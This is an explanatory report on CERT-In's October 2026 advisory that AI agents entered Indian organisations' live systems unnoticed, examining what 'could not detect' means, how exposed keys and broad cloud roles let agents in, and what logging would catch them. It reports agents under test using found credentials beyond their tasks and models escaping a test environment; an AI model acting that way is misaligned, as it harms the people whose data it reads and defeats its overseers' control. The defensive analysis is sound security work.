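# Why Indian organisations did not detect the AI agent intrusions that CERT-In reported in October 2026

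## What did CERT-In report in October 2026?

On 15 October 2026, the Indian Computer Emergency Response Team (CERT-In) announced that AI agents had gained unauthorised access to the systems of Indian organisations, which "could not detect the unauthorized access on their own". CERT-In, which belongs to the electronics and IT ministry, handles the national response to cyber attacks, according to Hindustan Times' *The two kinds of AI attacker CERT-In flagged* (2026). Some of the agents belonged to AI companies that were testing them. Those companies found the access when they reviewed their own work, and told CERT-In. Other agents were publicly available tools that criminals used to try to make money.

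In January 2026, PIB, the Indian government's press office, described CERT-In as the cornerstone of the country's cybersecurity framework. Section 70B of the Information Technology Act 2000 lets the agency require organisations to report unauthorised access, among other things, according to *Indian Computer Emergency Response Team issues blueprint for reducing exposure* (2026), a briefing by the law firm JSA. CERT-In also publishes numbered advisories that describe a threat, rate its severity and recommend how to respond.

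CERT-In had warned about AI-driven attacks at least twice earlier in the year. On 26 April it issued an advisory on frontier models, the most capable AI models of the day, which could now find flaws in software, write code to exploit them and run multi-stage attacks with very little human help. Zee Business' *CERT-In flags ‘high-severity’ AI cyber risks amid Claude Mythos concerns* (2026) gives the advisory's number as CIAD-2026-0020. The advisory was rated "high" severity and reported no specific incidents, according to OECD's *India's CERT-In Issues High-Severity Warning on AI-Driven Cyber Threats* (2026). In a 38-page blueprint for defending against AI-assisted attacks, published on 25 May, CERT-In (2026) listed weak credentials and misconfigured systems among the risks. The October announcement, by contrast, reported actual intrusions at Indian organisations. The Straits Times' *Rogue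 AI agents broke into Indian firms’ live systems, government says* (2026) called it the country's first official account of its kind.

### Agents, credentials, roles and logs

CERT-In defines an AI agent as software that can plan work on its own, issue commands, use tools and act on the internet over long periods. An agent breaks a goal into steps, runs a command and uses the result to choose the next one. It can do this for hours without anyone approving each step, whereas a chatbot waits for a new question after each answer.

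A live system, also called a production system, is a computer system in real use, such as the database that holds a company's customer records. Programmers try out changes on a separate copy filled with invented customers. An agent that strays from the test copy into the live database is reading real people's information.

Programs use credentials to identify themselves to other programs, for example when a shop's website fetches an order from the shop's database. A credential may be a password, a key (a long string of characters that does the same job), or a connection setting, which is a line of text that tells the program where the database is and often includes the password. An exposed credential is one that outsiders can find, usually because somebody was careless. For example, a programmer might type a key into the code and then upload the code to a public repository, a website where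 developers store and share their work. Deleting the key later doesn't fix this, because the repository keeps earlier versions of every file and anybody can still find the key there.

Companies that rent computing from a cloud provider can also misconfigure their cloud service roles. A cloud service role is a bundle of permissions that a program takes on while it works. It is one kind of non-human identity, which is an account or key used by software rather than a person. A program that saves backups into one folder needs only a role that can write to that folder, but a hurried administrator may give it access to all of the company's storage so that nothing breaks. CERT-In calls a role this broad "permissive". Anyone who gets control of the program can read everything the role can read.

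Finally, a log is a system's record of who did what and when. Logs are often the only trace an intruder leaves, but to detect the intrusion, somebody has to read them or write a rule that sets off an alarm when a suspicious entry appears.

### The October advisory and the disclosed cases

CERT-In announced the intrusions on 15 October in advisory CIAD-2026-0049, "AI Agents as Attack Vectors", which is listed on its *Advisories* page with a severity rating of "critical". The advisory came out late on a Thursday night, according to Business Standard's *Cert-In advisory on AI calls for tighter cybersecurity controls* (2026). CERT-In sorts the incidents into those in which agents under test exceeded their tasks and those in which attackers used open-source agent tools. It counts the AI agent as the attacker in both categories, although criminals chose to launch the attacks in the second and CERT-In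 does not report that anyone chose to launch those in the first.

CERT-In learned of the incidents from companies that develop AI models, which came forward voluntarily, and through forensic analysis of suspicious activity. It also did some threat hunting, which means searching systems and networks for intruders without waiting for an alarm.

The disclosed cases all come from providers' voluntary reports. The providers had been running their models on the internet for research and evaluation, and the models reached the live systems of Indian organisations and read business records, including personal data and confidential material. They got in using credentials and connection settings exposed in application configuration and public code repositories, and through permissive cloud service roles. None of the organisations noticed the access. In every case, the provider discovered it in an internal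 review.

CERT-In states that the models' actions went beyond what their assigned tasks authorised. If this is accurate, the providers had not told the models to enter these systems. CERT-In does not explain why the models did so or describe the tasks. Hindustan Times refers to safety tests, while the Reuters story in The Straits Times places the cases in a debate about testing models with advanced hacking abilities. Either may be right, but CERT-In's phrase, "research and evaluation activity", is broader than both. It would equally fit an agent that found a working key while doing a routine office task.

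CERT-In observed agents "re-deriving and re-using the same exposed credential in separate operations", which suggests that the access was more than a lucky one-off. After an agent had worked out a key and used it, an agent in a separate operation worked out the same key, and it still worked. Presumably nobody had replaced the key in the meantime, as one would expect if nobody knew it had leaked.

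CERT-In reports only that the agents read data in the disclosed cases. It does not report that they altered or deleted anything. Pereira (2026), in *Black October Gets Worse*, goes further and writes of "data exfiltration", which means carrying data out of a system. CERT-In's account of these cases doesn't support that claim as it stands. However, the difference between reading and exfiltration is smaller than it sounds, because an agent that reads a record over the internet has received its contents, and a provider that keeps records of its tests may well have ended up with a copy. What the providers did with any such copies is unknown.

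The organisations did not notice the intrusions, so the account of what the agents did comes from the agents' providers. CERT-In refers to "the recorded activity", which suggests that it relied on the providers' records of the tests. Those records may be excellent, but they come from only one party, and the public has not seen them.

### The criminal campaign

CERT-In found the criminal campaign through its own threat hunting, so this evidence does not depend on anyone admitting to it. The attackers used what CERT-In calls "AI-native offensive-security frameworks". In offensive security, a legitimate trade, a company pays specialists to break into its systems and find the holes before a criminal does. A framework is the specialists' toolkit, and in an AI-native one, agents do much of the work that the specialists would otherwise do by hand. These toolkits are open source, so anyone can download,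 modify and rename them. CERT-In reports that attackers keep doing this, and that it saw a large number of deployments on infrastructure in multiple countries. A deployment is a running copy of a toolkit, so this is evidence that the tools are easy to get, but it does not show how many Indian entities were attacked.

In this campaign, the time between initial access and final impact fell from days to a few hours, which left defenders much less time to detect the intruder. "Final impact" is the point at which the attacker does the intended damage. In attacks for money, that usually means stealing data, locking files for ransom or moving funds.

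CERT-In also reports that the attackers ran several agents in parallel for "hours to days". The few hours mentioned above run from entry to damage. The longer figure probably also includes the time spent looking for a way in, perhaps at many organisations at once, though CERT-In doesn't say so.

Victims that had cleaned up incompletely came under attack again within days, on a greater scale. (The Reuters story in The Straits Times has "at greater depth", which would mean further into the same systems. CERT-In's word is "scale", which sounds more like a larger number of systems.) This could happen if an organisation changed the one password it knew the attacker had used but left two other keys in the same configuration file. An agent would need very little time to find those keys, and sending it back would cost the attacker almost nothing.

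These observations come from the agency that investigated the attacks, which counts in their favour. But CERT-In gives only a general description, "from days to a few hours", with no number of victims, no average and no account of which earlier attacks it is comparing with. This is good evidence that some attacks in this campaign moved very fast, but not of how fast a typical attack with such tools moves. Kanchwala's *AI Agents Have Accessed Indian Firms’ Systems & Sensitive Data Without Permission* attributes to CERT-In the broader claim that agents found and exploited security gaps faster and at greater scale than human attackers do, and the same caution applies to that claim.

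CERT-In describes the root weaknesses in all the recent incidents involving AI agents, both the disclosed cases and the criminal campaign, as "conventional". They included credentials and keys exposed in source code, in the histories of public repositories and in configuration files, according to The New Indian Express' *AI agents access confidential data, India's cybersecurity agency issues 'critical' alert* (2026). Exploiting them did not require an unusually capable AI system, since people have been finding passwords in public code for years. CERT-In had also warned about weak credentials in its blueprint less than five months earlier. The agents added persistent searching and, in the criminal campaign, speed.

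### What CERT-In has not disclosed

CERT-In named neither the AI model providers nor the organisations whose systems the agents entered, though the plural "providers" implies that more than one company came forward. OpenAI and Anthropic had both reported earlier in 2026 that their models had broken into outside systems. On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped a test environment and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. But as Kanchwala points out, CERT-In has not connected the Hugging Face breach to the cases in India or tied those cases to a particular company. On 30 October, two weeks after the advisory, Pereira wrote that the agents and models were still unidentified, and no names appear to have surfaced by early December.

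The public record does not give the number of cases either. CERT-In refers to "multiple voluntary disclosures", and Business Standard to "several" Indian organisations. Even a count of disclosures would not give the number of cases, since one provider could report access to a dozen organisations in a single message. The actual number could also be higher than the number disclosed, because disclosure was voluntary and CERT-In's account leaves out any provider that never reviewed its tests, or that reviewed them and did not report what it found.

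CERT-In also gave no dates, saying only that it received the disclosures "recently". This may be the most frustrating omission for explaining why nobody noticed. Without the dates on which an agent first got in and the provider reported it, outsiders can't work out how long the access went unnoticed. The duration matters because missing an intruder for four months is a rather different failure from missing one for a night.

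CERT-In did not name the sectors either. Pereira mentions the advisory alongside reports that smaller Indian lenders lost ₹300 crore (three billion rupees) to cyberattacks in two months. Those lenders may have been victims of the criminal campaign, but nothing in CERT-In's account indicates that they were. The campaign's financial motive doesn't indicate it either, because criminals who want money attack hospitals and factories as well as lenders.

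CERT-In also does not say how many business records the agents read, or how many people had personal data in them. The agents could have read a handful of invoices or an entire customer database.

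## What does "could not detect" cover?

CERT-In mentions detection twice in the October advisory. After outlining both the tests that went astray and the criminal attacks in its general description, it writes: "The affected organizations could not detect the unauthorized access on their own." Later, in its account of the disclosed cases, it writes that "none of the affected organizations detected the access". The second statement is similar to the first, but it is weaker and may cover fewer organisations.

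### Does it include the victims of the criminal campaign?

The "none" sentence covers only the disclosed cases, but the "could not" sentence might cover every organisation in the advisory. It comes directly after a list of how all the incidents came to light, and nothing in it limits it to the disclosed cases. A reader who stopped there would conclude that the criminals' victims had missed the intrusions too.

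However, CERT-In's wording suggests that the "could not" sentence covers only the disclosed cases. In the same description, CERT-In uses "unauthorized access" for what the agents under test did and "reconnaissance, exploitation and financially motivated intrusions" for what the criminals did. It calls the victims "organizations" in the disclosed cases and "entities" in the criminal campaign. The "could not" sentence uses "unauthorized access" and "organizations". This isn't conclusive, because agencies don't draft advisories as carefully as statutes and the writer may simply have varied the words.

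CERT-In also reports that some of the criminals' victims had tried to clean up their systems before the attackers returned. These victims must have known by then that something was wrong, but they needn't have detected the intruder. They may have come to work and found their files locked, or an outsider may have told them. Only a few hours passed between entry and damage, so the damage could easily have been the first sign of trouble. The attempted repairs are therefore compatible with the broad reading.

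The news agencies reported the failure to detect intrusions only for the disclosed cases. The Reuters story in The Straits Times and the Press Trust of India story in The New Indian Express both say that no affected organisation noticed, before they turn to the criminals. (The summary of Business Standard's story says that "most" companies, rather than all, failed to notice.) Limiting the claim to the disclosed cases is the safer reading of the advisory, because CERT-In states outright that nobody noticed in those cases, while it is unclear whether any victim of the criminal campaign spotted the intruder before the damage.

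### How the incidents came to light

CERT-In's three sources, namely provider disclosures, forensic analysis and threat hunting, reveal different amounts about whether the victims had noticed anything.

A provider can see from its own records that its agent used a key and read some files. It can't normally see whether this set off an alarm at the organisation that held the files, so CERT-In must have had some other way of knowing that nobody noticed the intrusion.

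Forensic analysis means studying the traces an attack leaves, such as logs and the contents of disks. CERT-In gives the voluntary disclosures and the threat hunting their own headings, but not the forensic work. The forensic work most likely contributed to the account of the criminal campaign. An investigator has to establish when the attackers got in and when they did the damage to work out that they needed only a few hours, and the victim's own systems are the obvious place to look for both times.

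Forensic analysis also has to start from something suspicious, and CERT-In does not say who found it. According to PIB, the agency supports incident investigations with its forensic capabilities, so a victim may have called it in. It also runs a centre that monitors cyber threats and attack campaigns, so its own staff may have seen the activity first. If a victim called, it had already noticed something, even if it needed help to understand what. The phrase "on their own" would fit such a victim quite well.

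Threat hunters may start with the attackers rather than the victims. CERT-In saw copies of the criminals' tools running on infrastructure in multiple countries, which suggests that its staff were looking at the attackers' machines as well as at Indian networks. A hunter who finds an attacker's server may find a list of targets on it, which would identify the victims but not show whether any of them already knew about the intrusion.

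### Four things that "detect" can mean

Suppose that an AI agent finds a distributor's database key in a public code repository. At two in the morning it uses the key to read 3,000 invoices. (The example is invented.) The distributor could detect this in any of four senses:

- **Recording the access.** The database adds a line to its log with the time, the key, the address the request came from and the records it returned.
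- **Raising an alert.** Somebody has written a rule that sends a message whenever one key reads more than 500 invoices in an hour, and the message goes out.
- **Recognising an intrusion.** An employee reads the message the next morning. She could decide that it was the month-end report and delete it. Or she could check, find that none of the company's programs was running at that hour, and conclude that an outsider has the key.
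- **Recognising an AI agent.** She works out that the outsider was an AI agent, not a person at a keyboard or a simple script. She may never manage this, because a single request from any of them can leave the same line in the log.

The most natural reading of CERT-In's statement is that nobody recognised an intrusion. CERT-In says the organisations failed to detect "unauthorized access", and a database can log a request without anyone establishing that the request was unauthorised. On this reading, the distributor failed to detect the intrusion even if its log was perfect and the employee deleted the alert. So did any company that kept no logs. CERT-In doesn't report how many organisations were in each position. Those numbers would be useful because the distributor needs somebody to read its alerts, while a company without logs needs to start keeping them.

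According to CERT-In, the organisations in the disclosed cases missed the access itself, not just the fact that an AI agent was responsible. A company that noticed an intruder using its key and cancelled the key would have detected the access, even if it thought the intruder was human.

### "Could not", "did not" and "did not report"

The "none" sentence means that the organisations did not detect the access. Taken literally, the "could not" sentence is the stronger claim that they were unable to detect it. To establish this, CERT-In would have had to find out whether each organisation kept logs, how long it stored them and whether anyone there had the tools to search them. CERT-In may have done this, but it does not describe doing so.

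It may not have intended the stronger claim either. In everyday use, "could not detect" can mean "did not manage to detect", as when people say they couldn't find their keys when the keys were in their coat pocket. In this sense, the two sentences agree.

Whether the organisations were unable to detect the access depends on facts that CERT-In has not published. If the access was recorded in a log that nobody read, the organisation could have detected it. If the system kept no log, nobody could have reconstructed the access afterwards, although the organisation could have switched logging on beforehand. If the agent's requests looked exactly like those of the program that normally used the key, even a careful employee might have read the log and seen nothing odd, and "could not detect" would be a fair description.

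An organisation can also detect an intrusion and fail to report it. If a company noticed an intruder in its database, changed the key and told nobody, it would have looked to CERT-In like a company that noticed nothing, at least until somebody asked. Even then, the company would have had a reason to deny noticing the intrusion, since CERT-In can require organisations to report unauthorised access and the company would have to admit that it had not done so.

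How much this matters depends on how CERT-In reached its conclusion. It might have questioned the organisations and inspected their systems, which would be good evidence that they had not noticed the access. Or it might have compared the providers' disclosures with the incident reports it already held and found no match, which would show only that nobody had reported the access. CERT-In doesn't say which. It is hard to believe that all the organisations were hiding something, but one or two could have been.

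### Why the cases give no detection rate for India

In the "none" sentence, CERT-In adds that providers disclosed the incident "in every case", which is true by definition because the group includes only cases that a provider disclosed. It is still a finding that no organisation had noticed before the provider came forward, since some might have.

However, how cases entered the group limits what anyone can infer from the finding. CERT-In heard of a case by this route only if an agent got into a live system, the provider found the intrusion in its review, and the provider decided to report it. An organisation that noticed an agent trying to get in and blocked it might never have entered the group. Its staff would probably have blamed an ordinary hacker, and nobody would have corrected them, because the provider's reviewers would have had little to find.

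As an invented example, suppose that agents under test find working keys to 100 Indian organisations. Sixty notice straight away and cancel the key before the agent has read any records. The other forty notice nothing. The providers then review their tests for cases in which an agent read somebody's records, and they find and report ten of the forty. CERT-In can now truthfully announce that none of the ten affected organisations detected the access, even though 60 of the original 100 did.

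In a second scenario, only five of the 100 organisations notice in time, so the detection rate is 5% instead of 60%. The providers again find and report ten cases, and CERT-In makes exactly the same announcement. The announcement therefore can't be used to tell whether the rate is 60% or 5%.

A second bias would make Indian organisations look worse than they are. The agents got in through exposed credentials and overly broad cloud roles, so organisations that had avoided both mistakes were much less likely to appear among the cases. An organisation that leaves a key in public code is probably also less likely than average to read its logs. If so, the disclosed cases over-represent the organisations least likely to notice an intruder.

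The same caution applies to the criminal campaign, because CERT-In does not report how many victims cleaned up completely or how many targets stopped the attackers at the start. An attack blocked at the first attempt would have left investigators little to examine.

More than one provider reported intrusions, and none of the several organisations involved had noticed them. One unusually stealthy agent or one strange test might have explained reports from a single provider, but that is less plausible when the agents belonged to different companies.

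The real bias is also probably weaker than the one in the invented example, because it excludes only organisations that stopped an agent before it read anything. Organisations that noticed afterwards are not excluded, since the provider's records would still show that the agent had read their data, and the provider could still report it. None of the organisations in the disclosed cases noticed between the access and the disclosure, even though some had more than one opportunity because agents used the same credential again in separate operations. This suggests that organisations rarely notice an agent once it has got in with a working credential and begun to read.

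CERT-In has not published the number of organisations, which we would need to estimate how rarely such organisations notice the access. Suppose there were five, each had the same chance of noticing, and providers reported the cases whether or not the organisation had noticed. If half of all such organisations notice, the chance that all five miss the access is 0.5⁵, or about 3%, so a detection rate that high would be hard to believe. If one in five notices, the chance is 0.8⁵, or about 33%, so five misses would be no surprise.

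The calculation also assumes that the organisations failed independently. If three of the five had hired the same contractor, who set up their databases in the same way and switched off the same alerts, their failures would count as closer to one failure than to three.

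## How did the agents get in without raising an alarm?

The agents in the disclosed cases got in with working credentials, so the systems treated them as legitimate users. Common security tools mostly look for signs of a break-in, such as malicious software or a long run of wrong passwords, and an intruder with a working credential leaves few of those signs. In the route CERT-In describes, somebody leaves a credential or connection setting exposed, a live system accepts it as genuine, and the agent reads records. CERT-In has published no logs or security settings from the affected organisations, so any explanation of why no alarm was raised has to rely on how such systems usually work.

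### Somebody leaves a credential exposed

The invented distributor's database key sits in a public code repository. When an agent opens the file that contains the key, the request goes to the company that hosts the repository. The distributor's own systems record nothing, so its staff have nothing to notice.

If the key is in the code that a page on the distributor's own website runs in the visitor's browser, every customer who opens the page downloads the key. The web server records the agent's visit, but the visit looks like all the others. An intruder may not even need to visit the site. In *Keys on Doormats*, Demir, Vekaria and colleagues (2026) found working keys by searching an archive of web pages that someone else had collected.

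Leaked keys do trigger some warnings at this stage. Code-hosting platforms such as GitHub scan for them, and some cloud providers disable the ones they find or notify the owner. GitGuardian, a company that sells tools for finding leaked credentials, emails programmers when it detects one in code they have just made public. It sent 2.5 million of these emails in 2025, according to its report *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026). However, the email goes to whoever uploaded the code. That may be a contractor using a personal account, so the organisation that owns the key may never hear of it.

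Scanners also miss keys if they check only the source code. Demir and colleagues found that 62% of the exposures in browser code were in bundles, the files that automated tools assemble just before a website goes live. Even if a programmer keeps a key out of the source code, in the server's private settings, a badly configured tool can copy it into the bundle that every visitor downloads.

### The live system accepts it

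When the agent presents the distributor's key, the database confirms that the key is valid and opens a connection. If the database logs connections, it records a successful login by whichever program normally uses that key. The database can't detect that someone else now has the key.

A malware scanner wouldn't help, because it examines files and running programs on the distributor's own machines, and the agent presumably ran on computers its provider controlled and sent requests over the internet. CERT-In doesn't report that the agents under test installed anything on the systems they entered, so there may have been no malware to find.

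A firewall filters network connections according to rules, for example by the address they come from. Cloud storage and many databases have to accept connections from programs that run elsewhere, so the firewall lets those connections through. Administrators can restrict them to a short list of addresses, which might well have stopped the agents. But they have to update the list whenever a supplier moves its servers or an employee works from home, so they may be tempted to allow every address and rely on the key.

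Failed-login alerts count wrong passwords, so they work well against an attacker who guesses thousands of times. An agent with the right key gets in on the first attempt, so it produces no failures to count. An agent that had found several keys might have tried a few invalid ones first, but that would probably have caused too few failures to set off an alert.

Multi-factor authentication asks for a second proof of identity, such as a code sent to a phone, and is the usual defence against stolen passwords. But the program that copies the distributor's orders into its accounts overnight can't receive such a code. Microsoft states that workload identities, its term for the non-human identities that applications use, can't perform multi-factor authentication. In a blog post on protecting these accounts, Microsoft writes that enforcing it on them would "severely disrupt application functionality".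 So the key is often the only proof of identity required.

Microsoft lists two further problems with these accounts. They often have no formal lifecycle process, so nobody is responsible for retiring them, and they need to store their credentials somewhere. A program has to read its key from a file, and that file can end up in public. As a partial substitute for the second proof, Microsoft lets administrators with a premium licence set the conditions under which a program may connect.

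Multi-factor authentication might still have stopped an agent that found an administrator's password and used it on a login page meant for people, because the agent would have needed a second proof of identity. CERT-In does not report how many of the credentials belonged to people and how many to programs.

Permissive cloud roles make the problem worse, because the system treats any request within a role as permitted, however broad the role is. If an administrator has given access to anonymous users, an intruder doesn't even need a key. Google Cloud's *Cloud Audit Logs overview* explains that resources anyone can open without logging in don't generate audit logs, to protect users' identities. An organisation that had mistakenly made a folder public could therefore have switched on all of these logs and still have had no record of the agent's visit. CERT-In doesn't make clear which kind of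 role the agents used, or with which cloud provider.

### The agent reads records

An intruder who only reads the distributor's invoices leaves them unchanged and usable, so the only trace is a line in a log, if the system keeps one. If the intruder encrypts the files for ransom, an employee will notice on trying to open one. Altered records may take longer to notice, but eventually an account doesn't balance or a customer complains.

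On 9 October, six days before the October advisory, CERT-In warned about an attack in which credentials stolen from lenders and payment companies were used to order transfers into accounts that the attackers controlled, according to The Hacker News' *CERT-In Warns AI Agents Accessed Sensitive Data at Indian Organizations During Testing* (2026). (CERT-In has not said whether that attack is related to the criminal campaign.) Payment systems, like databases, generally accept requests made with valid credentials. But somebody will eventually look for missing money, while the business records in the disclosed cases stayed where they were, so there was no similar loss to notice.

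Many cloud systems do not log reads unless the customer asks for it. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, classes reading a stored file as a "data event", which its logging service leaves out by default, according to AWS's *Enabling CloudTrail event logging for S3 buckets and objects*. It leaves these events out because they are often high in volume and AWS charges extra to log them, as AWS's *Logging data events* explains. Google Cloud's logs of data access can grow very large, so they are also off by default, except for those of its data-analysis service, BigQuery.

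Suppose an online shop gets 50,000 visits a day, each visit reads 40 product records, and the shop changes 500 records a day. (The numbers are invented.) A log of every read would grow by two million lines a day, and a log of changes by 500. Most companies would rather not pay to store the two million lines, especially if they see no reason to look at them.

The clearest contrast in the default settings is between administration and data, rather than between changes and reads. AWS counts uploading or deleting a stored file as a data event, just like reading one, so its defaults leave out all three. Google's logs of administrative activity, such as changing who may open a folder, are always on and can't be disabled by customers, according to Google Cloud's *Enable Data Access audit logs*. A customer who kept the default settings would have a record of an intruder who changed the permissions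 on a folder, but none of an intruder who already had permission and read everything inside.

It is unknown whether the affected organisations had left these defaults in place, or whether they used AWS or Google at all.

### Which weaknesses were "conventional"?

CERT-In's finding that the root weaknesses were conventional comes with a list, which covers both the disclosed cases and the criminal campaign. As The Hacker News reports it, the list includes:

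- credentials and keys exposed in source code, the history of public repositories, configuration files, client apps (the programs that customers install) and public web pages;
- old, unused and test APIs that were still reachable from the internet, an API being the part of a system that takes requests from other programs;
- keys to payment APIs stored in plain text, so that anyone who could open the file could use them;
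- roles in cloud and backend-as-a-service systems (ready-made databases and login systems that app developers rent) that let ordinary or even anonymous users read and write widely;
- management interfaces, the control panels that administrators use, left open to the internet;
- application middleware, the software that connects a company's programs to each other, left without security updates, with weak credentials or without multi-factor authentication.

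CERT-In does not report how often each weakness occurred. For the disclosed cases, it names only exposed credentials and connection settings, and permissive cloud roles, so the unpatched middleware may well have featured only in the criminal campaign. This matters for detection because an attacker who exploits unpatched software usually has to send it something abnormal, which a security tool might recognise, while a request with a valid key can look normal.

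The agents got in by "conventional" means, but they could still be hard to spot. Leaked passwords are one of the oldest problems in computer security, yet an intruder who uses one correctly is still among the harder ones to detect. Preventing the access by replacing the leaked credential is easier than noticing it later.

### How common are leaked credentials?

Leaked credentials are very common, and their owners often leave them working for years. GitGuardian scanned the 1.94 billion commits (saved changes to a program's code) that programmers made public on GitHub in 2025 and found 28.65 million new credentials, 34% more than the year before and well over twice the 11 million it found in 2021. GitGuardian profits when companies worry about leaks, and many of these credentials may never have opened anything important. But if only one in a thousand gave access to real business records, that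 would still be more than 28,000 in one year.

How long leaked keys keep working is more relevant to the Indian cases. Of the leaked credentials that GitGuardian confirmed as working in 2022, nearly 70% still worked in January 2025 and over 64% in January 2026. GitGuardian also found that 77% of the keys it had confirmed in 2025 were still valid, along with 70% of those from 2024 and 66% of those from 2023. Owners who don't replace a key soon after it leaks seem rarely to do so later.

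One reason teams don't replace keys is that doing so can break things. A company may have copied the same key into several programs, its build system and a supplier's settings, and it has to change every copy. If it misses one, something stops working, perhaps the payments page. GitGuardian reports that many teams do nothing because that doesn't break anything today.

Demir and colleagues looked at live websites instead of code repositories. They searched the home pages of about ten million sites, archived in September 2025, for keys to 14 services, including cloud storage, payments and email. They tested each candidate with the relevant service to rule out dead keys and random strings, and 1,748 worked. This is a small number for ten million sites, but it is a minimum because their software had detected 557 types of credential and they tested only those for the 14 services. The owners of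 working keys included a bank that regulators consider critical to the world's financial system.

The keys had been exposed for 12 months on average, and the longest for five years, which was as far back as the researchers looked. They started with keys that were exposed in September 2025 and traced them backwards, so the average under-represents keys removed within a day or two. This hardly matters here, because an agent searching the web on a given day also finds a disproportionate share of long-exposed keys.

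India accounted for 4.7% of all the sites in this study but 15.7% of those that exposed a working key. Part of the gap may come from the choice of services, since one of the 14 was Razorpay, an Indian payments company that had issued 134 of the 1,748 keys. But even if all 134 came from Indian sites, India's share without them would still be about 9% or more, almost twice its share of all the sites. The researchers inferred each site's country from data on Chrome users, so these shares are approximate. They still suggest that leaked keys are a bigger problem in India than in most countries, which would make India a likely place for an agent to come across one.

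When the researchers emailed the owners, 53 acknowledged the message, and 39 of them had not known about the exposure. Few of the people contacted replied, and those who had known may have been less willing to reply. Still, the responses show that an organisation can publish its own key for months without realising, which leaves it no particular reason to watch how the key is used.

Some owners also misjudged what their keys could do. One developer of software for radio transmitters told the researchers that his keys could only read public material, then discovered that they gave full access to the code that drone and toy manufacturers install in their products.

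*28,000 Exposed Git Repositories Leak Credentials* (Abdullahi, 2026) reported in August that researchers had found active credentials for AWS, OpenAI, GitHub and the payments company Stripe in 28,000 exposed repositories.

### Why could agents use the same credential again?

Agents re-derived and reused one exposed credential in separate operations, so the organisation that owned it had at least two chances to notice the unauthorised use.

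How damning this is depends on the time between the operations, which CERT-In does not give. If a provider ran the same test ten times in one afternoon, ten agents could have used the key before the organisation had time to notice. If the operations were three months apart, the organisation had three months to find the leak. Research on how long keys last makes a long gap quite plausible, but it can't show that there was one.

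An organisation that missed one visit was more likely to miss the next. If the distributor's database doesn't log reads, the tenth visit will go unrecorded for the same reason as the first. Repetition might even make the access look more normal, since an employee who sees the same unfamiliar address every week may assume it belongs to a supplier.

The organisation may also have believed that it had fixed the problem. After Demir and colleagues sent their emails, the number of keys on the affected websites fell by 50% within two weeks, but the number of working keys fell by only about 26%. Many owners had taken the key off the page without cancelling it, which does nothing about the copies in archives or in the hands of somebody who has already found it. Some keys even reappeared on the sites later, probably by accident. (The share of sites that cancelled their keys after the emails was highest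 in Italy, followed by India and Japan, which suggests that Indian owners had lacked information more than willingness.)

The word "re-deriving" suggests that the later agent worked out the key itself rather than receiving it from the earlier one. If so, the key can't have been very well hidden, and other outsiders could probably have found it too. This is weaker evidence than if two different people had found the key, because two copies of the same model, given similar tasks, are likely to search in similar places.

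### Was any of this specific to AI?

Attackers don't need AI to use exposed keys. GitGuardian describes the old keys in its sample as "exploitable by anyone who finds them". Demir and colleagues recount that in 2016, attackers found an Amazon key in Uber's code on GitHub and used it to reach the private data of 57 million users. Finding keys in bulk doesn't require AI either. The researchers used TruffleHog, a free program that recognises the format of more than 800 kinds of credential.

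CERT-In stresses speed as the difference, but its evidence for this comes from the criminal campaign. In the fastest comparable case with a published figure, which Google's threat intelligence group reported in September, attackers used agents to harvest thousands of other organisations' credentials. They planned, built and ran the operation in under six hours, according to The Hacker News. That speed leaves little time to respond to an alarm, but it doesn't explain why there was no alarm in the disclosed cases, because a system that doesn't log reads will miss an intruder working at any speed. If an organisation does monitor the number of reads, an agent that reads 3,000 invoices in a minute is, if anything, easier to spot than a person who reads 50 a day.

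The agents' persistence and ability to work in parallel probably mattered more. A human attacker might not bother to read through ten years of an obscure distributor's old code on the chance of finding a password. An agent can do this for hours, and its operator can run many copies at once. An agent may also be able to use credentials that a simple scanner can't interpret. For example, it might read the code around a password with no recognisable format to find out which system the password opens. CERT-In doesn't report that the agents did this, but connection settings do take some reading to understand.

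A person who finds a stranger's working key also has to decide whether to use it, and most security testers know that using it without permission is a crime. In the disclosed cases, agents used the keys while doing other work, apparently without anyone deciding whether they should. A leaked key therefore exposes an organisation to badly supervised tests as well as to criminals.

AI tools have also added to the supply of leaked keys. GitGuardian found that 3.2% of the public commits made with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, in 2025 contained a credential, compared with 1.5% of all public commits. By December the difference had almost disappeared. GitGuardian also found that popular setup guides for connecting AI models to databases put the full connection setting, including the password, in a file that programmers often later publish. The programmers still chose to publish the code,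 and nothing links these leaks to the Indian cases.

CERT-In had warned in its May blueprint that as attacks get faster, the length of time for which weak credentials and misconfigured systems remain discoverable "becomes a critical cybersecurity risk factor". This is right, but if a key stays exposed for a year, it makes little difference whether an attack takes six hours or six days. The number of people and programs searching during that year, and how thoroughly they search, matter more. Agents make searches both more numerous and more thorough, so an organisation that leaked a key in 2022 without harm has less reason to expect the same outcome now.

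## What monitoring would have revealed the access?

An organisation in the disclosed cases would have had a good chance of noticing the agent if it had logged data reads and set an alert for keys used from unfamiliar addresses. Decoy credentials, which are fake keys that trigger an alarm when anyone tries them, might also have worked and cost less. By scanning its own code, the organisation could have found an exposed key before any agent did. CERT-In had recommended logging and alerts on unusual activity well before October, but it had written far less about leaked keys.

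### Scanning code for exposed keys

A secret scanner, such as TruffleHog, which Demir and colleagues used, searches for strings that match the format of a known type of key. A company can run it whenever a programmer saves a change and block any change that contains a key. The company can also scan all its existing code, including old versions of each file.

Searching public files for exposed keys could have shown an organisation that its key was public, perhaps years before an agent used it, but would not have revealed the access itself. A company that finds its key in a two-year-old file still needs logs to work out whether anybody used the key in those two years.

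A scanner checks only the code it is given. The invented distributor could scan its own repositories every night and still miss a copy that a contractor had made in a personal account. It would also have to scan its finished website, because most of the keys that Demir and colleagues found in browser code were in files that automated tools had assembled. Passwords that a person made up are harder to recognise than keys, unless they appear in a connection setting with a standard layout.

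Scanning code also does nothing about a permissive cloud role, because there may be no key to find. The company has to go through its cloud settings, compare what each role is allowed to do with what its program does, and remove the permissions the program doesn't use. CERT-In's *Blueprint for Reducing Exposure and Defending against AI-Assisted Vulnerabilities Exploitation*, published in May 2026, recommends checks of this kind under the names "cloud posture assessment" and "configuration audits".

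### Logging reads and spotting the odd ones

Alerts on unusual reads depend on the lines in a log of reads, and nobody can create those lines afterwards.

These logs need little storage. The invented online shop with two million reads a day would produce about one gigabyte of logs a day if each read added a 500-byte line. Half a year of logs would fit on an ordinary laptop. The cloud provider's charges for recording and searching the logs, and the time people spend reviewing them, probably deter companies more than storage does.

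A read log is less useful when several programs share a key. If five programs use the distributor's database key, an outsider using it looks like an undocumented sixth program. Giving each program its own key makes the log easier to interpret and lets the company cancel one key without breaking the other four programs.

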